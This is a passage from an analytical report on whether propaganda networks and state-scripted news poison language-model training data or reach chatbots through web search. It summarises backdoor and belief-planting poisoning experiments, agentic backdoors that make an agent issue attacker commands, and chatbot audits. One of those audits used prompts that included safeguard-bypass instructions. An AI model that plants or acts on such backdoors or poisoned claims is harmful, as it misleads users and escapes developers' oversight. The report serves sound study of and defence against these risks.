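Churina and colleagues' experiment on retraining models with false answers fits this account. When all the new text about the tested facts was false, the models' preferences shifted visibly after about 100,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the tokens in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The shift was abrupt and followed a long period of little change. When only a tenth of the new passages were false, the models seldom preferred the wrong answer.

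Damage to a model's general ability depends on the poison's share of the whole corpus. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training tokens were corrupted, then compared how well they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, approximately followed a power law:

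$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate by tokens, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the amount of poison stays fixed while the corpus doubles, the damage shrinks by a factor of $2^a$, as long as $C$ and $a$ stay the same. The researchers used much higher poison rates than those in backdoor experiments. A few hundred documents could therefore plant a working backdoor without causing general damage that a developer would notice.

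### From gibberish to public claims

In its audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab cites the 250-document result as evidence that so few documents can "compromise the answers of even very large" models, then turns to articles from the Pravda network. Centrum.cz's Czech news article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* goes further, claiming that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model, regardless of the model's size or how much clean data surrounds them.

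Souly and colleagues' documents contained only random tokens after a phrase that no ordinary user would type, so they held no information for a model to learn. The study didn't test whether 250 propaganda articles could outweigh other text on a subject, such as biological laboratories in Ukraine, and change a chatbot's answer when users ask in their own words. According to Anthropic's summary, it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or to more complex behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

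A model with 13 billion parameters is also no longer "very large", since Reflection AI's Beam has almost 40 times as many. In the largest run by Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents appeared about once every billion tokens on average. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 40 billion tokens apart. Chang and colleagues roughly estimated that gains from repeated exposure stop accumulating when the exposures are about 105 billion tokens apart, so the documents might still reinforce one another, but only weakly.

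The claim is most plausible for data voids. The name of an obscure company can work much like a trigger, because the model has almost no other text from which to learn what should follow it. DFRLab makes a version of this argument about the biolabs story, on which it finds little reporting from outside Russia. Even so, all 250 documents would have to reach the final corpus, which would take about 20,000 crawled pages at the average survival rate in *Olmo 3* of one in eighty. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into training data, and that the exact number of documents matters less.

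### Medical misinformation at 0.001%

Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues at New York University tested text closer to what a propaganda site or content farm publishes. They used a language model to write articles containing false medical claims and put them into the Pile, a popular public training corpus. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, poisoning 0.001% of the training data was enough to make a model more likely to spread medical errors. In one test, 2,000 articles made up a million of the 100 billion training tokens, and the model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

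TechSpot reports the more alarming figure that over 7% of answers at this poison rate contained incorrect information. Clean models also make medical errors, so the increase over a clean model is more informative. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

These results show that false articles can have an effect even when they are a very small share of the corpus, though they may have been a much larger share of the text on a given medical subject. For example, if 0.01% of a corpus were about one treatment, poison making up 0.001% of the corpus would be a tenth of that text. We would expect such a minority to cause a modest rise in harmful answers, which is a much weaker effect than making the false version the model's usual answer.

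The researchers estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so they assumed that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned text in the training data. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles instead, 2,000 might be enough. The Llama 2 figure is only a projection, although NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, describes the team as injecting misinformation into "the most popular LLMs, such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2".

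### Planted beliefs after chatbot training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a planted belief survives post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poisoned. The belief-manipulation poison covered 50 product comparisons and 50 false factual comparisons, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. If the researchers divided the poisoned tokens evenly, each comparison had about a million, roughly as much text as 1,000 news articles. They wrote only 40 training questions per comparison, so each model must have trained on the same short exchanges hundreds of times.

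Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. After both stages, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

This is good evidence that a belief planted in pretraining can survive at least a simple version of chatbot training. It doesn't show that 0.001% poison, the figure in the paper's abstract, is enough to do this, because the researchers tried lower poison rates only with the backdoor that produces gibberish. They also wrote all the poison as conversations between a user and an assistant, which few web pages resemble.

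Graf and colleagues measured how much of a planted preference remains after clean instruction tuning, meaning supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety examples. They wrote short exchanges that favoured one company in each of three pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing these exchanges, then instruction-tuned them. Using 20 new questions per pair, they counted how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, with poison rates given as a share of training tokens.

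| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At the higher poison rate, the largest base model's preference shifted by 19.0 points, but only 2.6 points remained after tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. A hundred times as much poison made almost no difference to the tuned version of the largest model. With only 60 test questions, effects of two or three points may be mostly noise.

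Results from the base models suggest that beliefs may depend on the amount of poison, not only its share of the training data. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given poison rate, larger models trained on more poison. The smallest model at 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both received somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model had trained on 11 times as much text. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

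In these base models, the amount of poison predicted the shift better than its share of the training data did, much as in the backdoor experiments. This is possibly because few web pages directly compare Citroën with Renault, so each corpus contained little other text to offset the planted exchanges. The larger models may also have learned more from each exchange. The result might not hold for a claim that thousands of pages contradict.

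Graf and colleagues also tested poison without the "User" and "Assistant" labels, which made it look less like a chatbot conversation. Removing the labels barely changed the effect on base models. After tuning, the unlabelled text had an effect of 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 points in the largest, but in the two smallest models its effect lasted slightly better than that of the labelled text. The larger models' results suggest that ordinary web pages may influence a finished chatbot less than Zhang and colleagues' dialogues did, although the unlabelled poison was still a question followed by an answer.

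### What later training removes

Some backdoors survive chatbot training much better than these preferences did. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that can act on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus so that a trigger would make an agent issue an attacker's command. They then trained the models on clean data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

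The backdoor worked more often in larger models. For the more effective of two triggers, the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompts on which it produced the command at least once. The rate was 13.1% for the model with 600 million parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. The success rate for a single attempt would be lower. In the largest model, the 32-attempt rate hardly changed between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. The other trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model, so a backdoor that survives post-training may still be unreliable.

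Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for brand preferences, in models of overlapping sizes. This may be because a backdoor links a distinctive phrase to one unusual response, whereas a preference is a small difference in probability between two names that appear in many other contexts in the training data. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of answers in general, so it could easily erase such a small difference. But nobody has tested both kinds of poison in the same models, and the two teams also used different post-training.

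Later training counteracts poisoning most effectively when it directly targets the behaviour that the poison was meant to change. Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor designed to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect after safety training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but DPO on clean safety data then disabled it. By the same logic, fine-tuning on correct answers about vaccines should weaken false claims about vaccines. False claims about an invented villa in Marseille are more likely to survive, because a developer is unlikely to include conversations about it.

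When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor also gradually became less reliable, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. DFRLab's description of successful poisoning as "the permanent compromise of an AI tool" is therefore too strong. Developers can't count on ordinary training to remove poison, but they don't always need to retrain the model from scratch.

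Slocum and colleagues found evidence that models can hold false claims firmly, but they added the claims to a chatbot that had already gone through post-training. Their evidence therefore does not show whether a claim learned in pretraining would survive all the training that comes afterwards, including post-training.

### How many pages a large corpus would take

In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens is 10 billion tokens, or 10 million articles of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) each. The Alliance for Securing Democracy estimates that the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. At that rate, the network would need almost three years to supply 10 million articles if every article entered the corpus, and more than 200 years if only one in eighty did.

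That comparison is somewhat unfair to the operator, because Zhang and colleagues spread their 0.1% over 100 comparisons. A single claim's portion would be about 0.001%, or 100,000 articles in this corpus. If success depends on the amount of poison rather than its share of the corpus, the million tokens that Zhang and colleagues used per comparison might be enough, which is only 1,000 articles.

If one in 80 crawled pages survives into the corpus, getting 1,000 articles into it would require 80,000 pages, and 100,000 articles would require 8 million. Centrum.cz reports that the Pravda network's German site published more than 800,000 articles in three years, so even the lower requirement would mean devoting about a tenth of that output to one claim. The operator might need still more pages, because Graf and colleagues' poison consisted of short exchanges, which repeat a claim far more often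 than news articles do. A thousand tokens of it contained roughly 20 exchanges, each favouring the same company, whereas an article of that length might state its main claim three or four times.

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of a training corpus through well-timed edits to Wikipedia. Such edits could alter an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the corpus they considered, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that corpus. Wikipedia supplies less than 0.05% of the tokens in the training mix that *Olmo 3* describes, so the same edits would poison at most about 0.003% of it.

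### Larger models and real web pages

All of these models are far smaller than today's leading chatbots. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, over 90 times as many as Souly and colleagues used in their largest run. A larger model can learn more from each false page, but it also learns more from the pages that contradict it. One experiment showed that poison persists better as models grow and another showed the reverse, so there is no sound way to extrapolate to a model of Beam's size.

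The post-training in these experiments was also much simpler than a commercial developer's. Graf and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues added DPO. Hu and colleagues included reinforcement learning, but only on command-line tasks, not on questions about the world. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers might remove a false claim about a subject it covers but leave a false claim about an obscure politician intact.

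No one has run these experiments with pages from a real network of cloned or spun sites. The machine-written medical articles come closest. Real pages could be less effective than the dialogues, because they state a claim less often and surround it with unrelated news. But their varied wording could make a claim easier for the model to use in an answer, as varied wording did in the experiments with biographies of invented people.

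Zhang and colleagues propose a way to test persistence at full scale. A developer could plant harmless backdoors in a large training run, at several poison rates, and check which ones still work in the finished chatbot. The same method would work for beliefs if the developer added spun articles about an invented, harmless subject, then asked the chatbot about it with web search turned off.

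## Whether chatbots learned the false claims or looked them up

Turning off web search is just as useful for testing chatbots that people already use. The fifth premise of the case for concern is that planted claims survive post-training. A commercial chatbot repeating a claim from a propaganda site supports this premise only if the model learned the claim in training rather than finding it through web search.

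### How to tell learning from retrieval

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries above Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not, according to the account quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026).

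The chatbots must have found Germain's page through search, because they repeated its claims within a day, and no developer can collect a page, pretrain a model on it and release the model that quickly. Schneier, a security researcher, presents the experiment as proof that anyone can poison training data by creating a website, but it involved retrieval rather than training. When some of the chatbots noted that the page might be a joke, Germain added a statement that it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. This also points to retrieval, since editing a web page does not change the weights of a finished model.

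Dates can also rule out training as the source of a claim, if the claim first appeared after the model's training data ends. The chatbot could have either learned an older claim in training or looked it up.

Citations are less conclusive. A link to a page is good evidence that the software fetched it, but Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. A missing link doesn't show that the model relied on its training. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that assesses news sites, found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways and cited sources in only one of them (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

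The most direct test is to ask the question with search turned off. But a question such as "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" implies that he did, and a model's answer may repeat this even if the model never trained on the story. Researchers could control for this by also asking about similar claims that they had made up and never published. If the model's answers repeated those claims just as often, repeating the propaganda claim would not be evidence that the model had learned it.

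Another approach is to look for memorised wording, as DFRLab did when it gave a model the opening of an RT article.

### Scripted news in China

The best evidence that commercial models have learned from mass-produced political text concerns Chinese newspapers. The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some news articles and directs newspapers, including commercial ones, to print them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

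The researchers first looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated public corpus drawn from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with the state articles, about 41 times as many pages as the corpus contains from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so most of the text reached the corpus through other sites.

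To count as a match, two documents of equal length needed to share about a fifth of their five-word sequences, so a page that quoted a few paragraphs of an official text could qualify. That is a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11, and deduplication with FineWeb's settings would almost never link such a pair. A deduplicated corpus can therefore contain millions of pages that repeat parts of the same official texts.

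To find out whether commercial models had trained on similar material, Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of the state articles. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced a close match for the rest. In January 2025, models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages no more often, although those phrases were easier to predict. DFRLab's tests lacked such a baseline. The result doesn't show which sources the models learned the phrases from, and many of the phrases probably also occur in speeches and official documents.

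A model can memorise a phrase without it affecting the model's answers about politics. To test for an effect, the researchers continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on other state-controlled news about similar topics from the same years, and a third on random Chinese web pages that did not match the state articles. Each copy then received the same simple post-training on English instructions. GPT-4o compared the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training.

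After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would have meant no difference. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it said no and called China a democratic country. After training on 64,000 random web pages instead, it still called China autocratic.

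Training on scripted articles in simplified Chinese also changed answers in other languages, especially in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share tokens with it. This agrees with Gaber and colleagues' finding that knowledge transfers poorly between languages that use different tokens.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The model trained on the state articles just before a light post-training, so it had little opportunity to forget them. Waight and colleagues regard the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and write that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. The experiment also didn't compare many reprints of one article with the same number of different articles, so it can't isolate the effect of repetition.

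If commercial models have learned a government's wording in one language, they should write more favourably about that government in that language. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 questions about China, each asked once in Chinese and once in English. The researchers translated the answers so the assistants could not tell which language each had been written in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions that were not about China.

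With a language model as the judge, the rate was higher for larger models, rising from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Scripted news is not the only possible explanation, because many people who write in Chinese may sincerely approve of their government, and censors delete criticism of it. The researchers then ran a broader test on 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They gave four models almost 5,000 prompts about these countries, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable the local-language answers tended to be compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers differed little from the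 English ones or were more critical.

The researchers also asked about the United States and China in the same languages and did not find this pattern, so it doesn't come from a generally friendlier tone in some languages. The result is still a correlation, though, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. In an online companion to the paper, Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase completions and language comparisons with newer models and got similar results.

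Together, these studies are good evidence that commercial models have learned a political slant from text produced under state control, though none is decisive alone, as the researchers acknowledge.

A government can also influence a model through its developer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of Waight and colleagues' prompts. Centrum.cz reports that Alice, a model from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian. These results may reflect what the developers did in post-training, so they are poor evidence of how web text affects models.

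### How state newspapers differ from cloned sites

China's scripted news resembles the output of a cloned network in that the same text appears in many outlets, and a reader of a commercial newspaper may not know that the party wrote it. Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning, although they think its influence on models has so far been unintentional.

The roughly 40,000 Pravda articles in DFRLab's audit made up 0.002% of one Common Crawl release, whereas pages that overlap with state articles make up 1.64% of the Chinese pages in CulturaX. The second share is several hundred times larger, although the two are not strictly comparable because the first covers all languages before filtering and the second covers only Chinese after filtering.

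Unlike operators of cloned websites, China's government can also remove other people's text that contradicts its own. The Chinese text used to train a model therefore contains many official claims and little criticism of them.

Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. A network of English-language clones can easily keep its wording consistent, but English is the most common language in most corpora. A network that published mainly in Armenian might come closer to meeting these conditions.

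The studies of China also did not test whether any model had learned a particular false story. They measured slant, and a model can describe a government more warmly without stating anything false. Their results support the idea that a large body of state text can change a commercial model's slant, but they provide little evidence about whether sixty cloned pages could make a model state that a prime minister owns a villa in Marseille.

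### Four audits with very different results

Most of the evidence about covert networks comes from audits, in which researchers put false claims to chatbots and count how often the answers repeat them. In the best-known audit, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on claims that the Pravda network had spread (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues put some of the same claims to four chatbots in April 2025.

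In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a study of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026). Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, summarises it in *AI Manipulation*. GDI tested two models in 2026 on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover.

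| Audit | Answers | Choice of questions | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 450 from 10 chatbots | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, each asked in three ways | Claim repeated, with or without a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from 4 chatbots | 13 yes-or-no questions about famous and obscure claims | Claim confirmed | 5% |
| Demos | 3,000 from 5 models | 50 claims from ten articles by one sanctioned organisation | Claim supported or amplified | 16.6% |
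| GDI | 256 from 2 models | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Claim repeated, even if the answer also questioned it | 70% and 71% |

The researchers all selected claims that they knew or suspected to be false, so none of these figures measures how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use. Much of the difference between their results comes from how they chose the questions and scored the answers.

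GDI's rate is high partly because its scoring counts an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer also flags the claim as doubtful. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude Sonnet 5 reported the Russian Defence Ministry's announcement but added that it had found no independent confirmation. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large in 48%. Those are about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, much closer to NewsGuard's result than GDI's 70% is.

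The same question can also produce different answers. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating the capture as fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, its 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions, and another 16 questions might have given quite a different rate.

NewsGuard's rate depends heavily on wording. It tested each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request intended to produce misinformation. Some of these requests included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. The AI Incident Database's copy of the full report gives the overall results but no separate rate for each kind of prompt. Writing propaganda on request is a different fault from misinforming someone who asked an honest question, and the 33.55% rate combines the two.

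Some of the failures did come from neutral questions. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the false story as fact. When it asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Trump's social media platform, six repeated the false claim, in many cases citing Pravda articles. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it, and none of their 32 answers cited a Pravda site. The chatbots and dates were not all the same, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

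### Data voids

Researchers first described data voids, subjects with little reliable coverage, as a problem for search engines. A search engine ranks the pages it has, so if a propaganda network has published the only articles on a subject, those articles come first. A chatbot that searches the web then receives them as material for its answer.

Alyukov and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. They asked chatbots three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were about more obscure claims, such as the story that US laboratories are developing biological weapons in Armenia. Only four of the 34 used the link to support the false claim. Most of the others cast doubt on it, although ten presented the Pravda article as one side of "conflicting reports".

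A fabricated story can create its own data void. According to GDI, mainstream media did not cover the capture of Volnoye because it had not happened, so the only coverage came from Russian state-aligned sites. Lawfare describes a similar problem with invented stories about Ukrainian corruption, which mention specific luxury properties such as the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus. Someone who searches for the hotel and the alleged buyer together is likely to find the fabrication, since few other pages mention both.

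Data voids also occur around real events in small countries. Centrum.cz reports that a journalist at the Estonian newspaper *Postimees* asked ChatGPT why Aivo Peterson, whom the report describes as a Russian agent in Estonia, was accused of treason. ChatGPT repeatedly cited the Russian state news agency TASS. There would have been far more independent reporting to find about a famous American defendant.

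Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative explanation to LLM grooming, reasoning that successful grooming would produce references to Pravda sites in answers to all kinds of questions. But the two explanations are compatible, because an operator that publishes millions of articles on minor subjects will fill many data voids, intentionally or not. A link shows what the software retrieved, so counting links can't establish how much a model learned from the same network in training.

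Obscurity alone also explains less than the researchers suggest. Five of their ten narrower questions produced no Pravda links. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with such links, and xAI's Grok gave the other six. Differences in how the companies' search systems select pages must therefore matter a lot.

Google's Gemini never cited a Pravda site, yet it gave about two thirds of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. It was also the least consistent of the four chatbots. Its false answers may have come from other web pages, from training or from guesswork. The researchers let each chatbot decide whether to search, as it would for an ordinary user, so they can't tell from their data which it was.

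### Which sources the chatbots used

The 33% in NewsGuard's report counts every repetition of the 15 claims, wherever a chatbot found them, though NewsGuard treats it as a measure of the Pravda network's influence. By the report's percentages, 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, and some of those debunked the claim, so at least 95 false answers had no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots, out of ten, that don't cite sources. But the network also republishes claims from Russian state media and other sites, where a chatbot could have found them directly.

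When chatbots in the audit cited the network, they had probably found its articles through search. One attributed the Azov story to a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results on March 6. That is too short a time for a model to learn the story in pretraining and be released to the public. The audit is therefore good evidence that chatbots retrieved the network's pages, but weak evidence that any model had learned from them in training.

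Other counts of links to the network are lower. According to Centrum.cz, the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited Pravda sites in response to only two of 30 questions, or about 7%, which is close to the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found.

Demos explicitly studied retrieval. Miller writes that placing false material where chatbots will find it, unlike attacking training data, works "without touching the model at all". According to lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Latvian report on the study, 16.6% of answers supported or amplified a claim, and another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the information came from a sanctioned source. About 52% rejected or refuted the claim.

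In one test of the foundation's extreme claims, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation when asked whether Ukraine was using dead soldiers' remains in meat products. The foundation is probably one of very few sources for this story, so a chatbot that searches for it faces a data void.

OpenAI replied that the model in the study was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Miller describes the five models as "frontier", but GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 were among their companies' smaller models. The rate for the best models of mid-2026 could have been lower.

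In *Haversack of RAG*, a critic at the security blog flyingpenguin accepts that chatbots play along with roughly one in six leading questions about invented stories, but argues that the study doesn't show that Russia deliberately rigged the websites to influence AI. The objection is fair, but it concerns the operator's aims, not the answers users receive.

GDI's results suggest that finding state-linked pages and agreeing with them are also separate problems. Claude read more Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites than Mistral but was less likely to present their claims as true. In another small test, removing such sites from Claude's search results did not clearly change how often it agreed with the claims. Counting links can therefore be a misleading way to judge which chatbot is more likely to misinform its users.

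### How many people see these answers

American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give people in the European Union at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. For each country, the calculation multiplies five numbers:

$$E=N\times u\times k\times q\times r$$

Here $N$ is the country's population and $u$ is the share of people who use chatbots for news, from a Reuters survey. Their product is the number of news-related visits a month, assuming each user makes one. $k$ is the share of these visits that concern Ukraine, and comes from Google Trends, which compares the popularity of search terms. $q$ is the average number of questions per visit, and $r$ is the share of answers with Russian influence, about 18%. The EU total is the sum of the results for each country.

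The last number, 18%, comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 prompts in five languages. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that almost a fifth of the answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. That share could include accurate answers, such as one that linked to TASS for the text of a Kremlin statement, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots misled anyone.

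ISD's prompts also weren't a representative sample of what people ask. They included neutral, biased and malicious questions, and the biased ones were more likely to produce Russian sources. Chatbots would probably cite Russian sources less often for users who ask mostly neutral questions. Euronews (2025) reports that Gemini refused some of the malicious prompts and that Grok sometimes linked to social media posts by RT journalists.

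Dividing 504,060 by 0.18 gives about 2.8 million answers on Ukraine a month. If 8% of them cited a Pravda site, as in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, the total would be about 224,000. If 1% used a Pravda link to support a false claim, it would be about 28,000. Depending on what is counted, the result ranges from about 28,000 to 504,060, an almost twentyfold difference, even with the other four numbers unchanged. The 8% and 1% rates come from questions about known falsehoods, so even they may be too high for ordinary use.

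The American Sunlight Project calls its estimate conservative because people who use chatbots for news probably do so more than once a month, and may ask more questions about news than about other subjects. These points are reasonable, but there are also reasons to think the estimate is too high. Google Trends shows a term's popularity relative to the other terms in the comparison. In the group's own example, a topic with half as many searches as the only other topic gets a third of the total. If the comparison leaves out other subjects people follow, such as sport or local news, Ukraine's share comes out too large.

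The group estimates 126,710 answers a month for Germany, where it says about 4% of people, or a little over 3 million, use chatbots for news. With the group's other assumptions, this implies that chatbots give these people about 700,000 answers on Ukraine a month, or roughly one for every five news visits. This is possible during a war in Europe, but no one has measured it.

Records of website visits provide a partial check. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin Russian sites between October and December 2025, including more than 88,000 from ChatGPT to RT. Many users never click on links, so the number of answers containing such links was probably much larger. But the visits came from several parts of the world and concerned all subjects, and some of the visitors may have already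 been looking for RT.

The American Sunlight Project describes its estimate as exposure to "groomed outputs", but its calculation does not involve training. Most of the state outlets whose links it counts also have far more human readers than the Pravda sites. The estimate is better evidence that Russian state media regularly appear in chatbots' answers than that cloned sites have changed what any model learned.

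### When a chatbot reads the same claim several times

Cloned sites could also exploit repetition when a chatbot reads its search results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the models had to choose one value. Because everything was invented, the models could not rely on facts from training.

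When the researchers named a source for each table, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They then gave the less trusted source an advantage in three different ways:

| How the prompt presented the social media version | Average shift in its favour |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 percentage points |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 percentage points |
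| One table, with both users named as sources | 6.2 percentage points |

When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version, even when the same user had posted both copies. When the table appeared once with two users named above it, the preference for the government's version remained. Repeating the text evidently influenced the models much more than the number of people who supported it.

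An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Further training worked better. The researchers trained one small model to answer the same way with and without the repeated table, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. The combination reduced the effect of repetition by 78% in conflicts between government and social media sources.

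A chatbot that searches the web can face a similar situation. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot supported its claim that Zelensky had banned Truth Social with three articles from the same Pravda site. If it had also found one reliable article denying the ban, the false articles would still have outnumbered it three to one. An operator would need only enough pages to fill several of the search results for one question, rather than thousands.

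Looking like a newspaper might also help a site. The models Schuster and colleagues studied gave more weight to newspapers than to individuals based only on invented names, and more weight to newspapers with a large stated circulation. A fake newspaper such as CopyCop's *Miami Chronicle* could therefore benefit from its name when a chatbot finds it in a search.

The experiment used short tables and multiple-choice questions, and the models could not reason step by step before answering. Real search results differ in length and detail, and a chatbot may already have learned something about the subject. The repeated tables were also identical, so it is unclear how well the result applies to spun articles. If models respond mainly to repeated wording, exact copies could have more effect than reworded ones when a chatbot reads them, even though exact copies are the easiest to remove from a training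 corpus.

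## Defences and their costs

Developers and search companies need different defences at different stages. Deduplicating a training corpus does not filter the pages that a chatbot reads live, and a model may still repeat a claim it learned from a site that search engines have since hidden. Nearly all of these defences also affect honest publishers.

### Excluding whole sites

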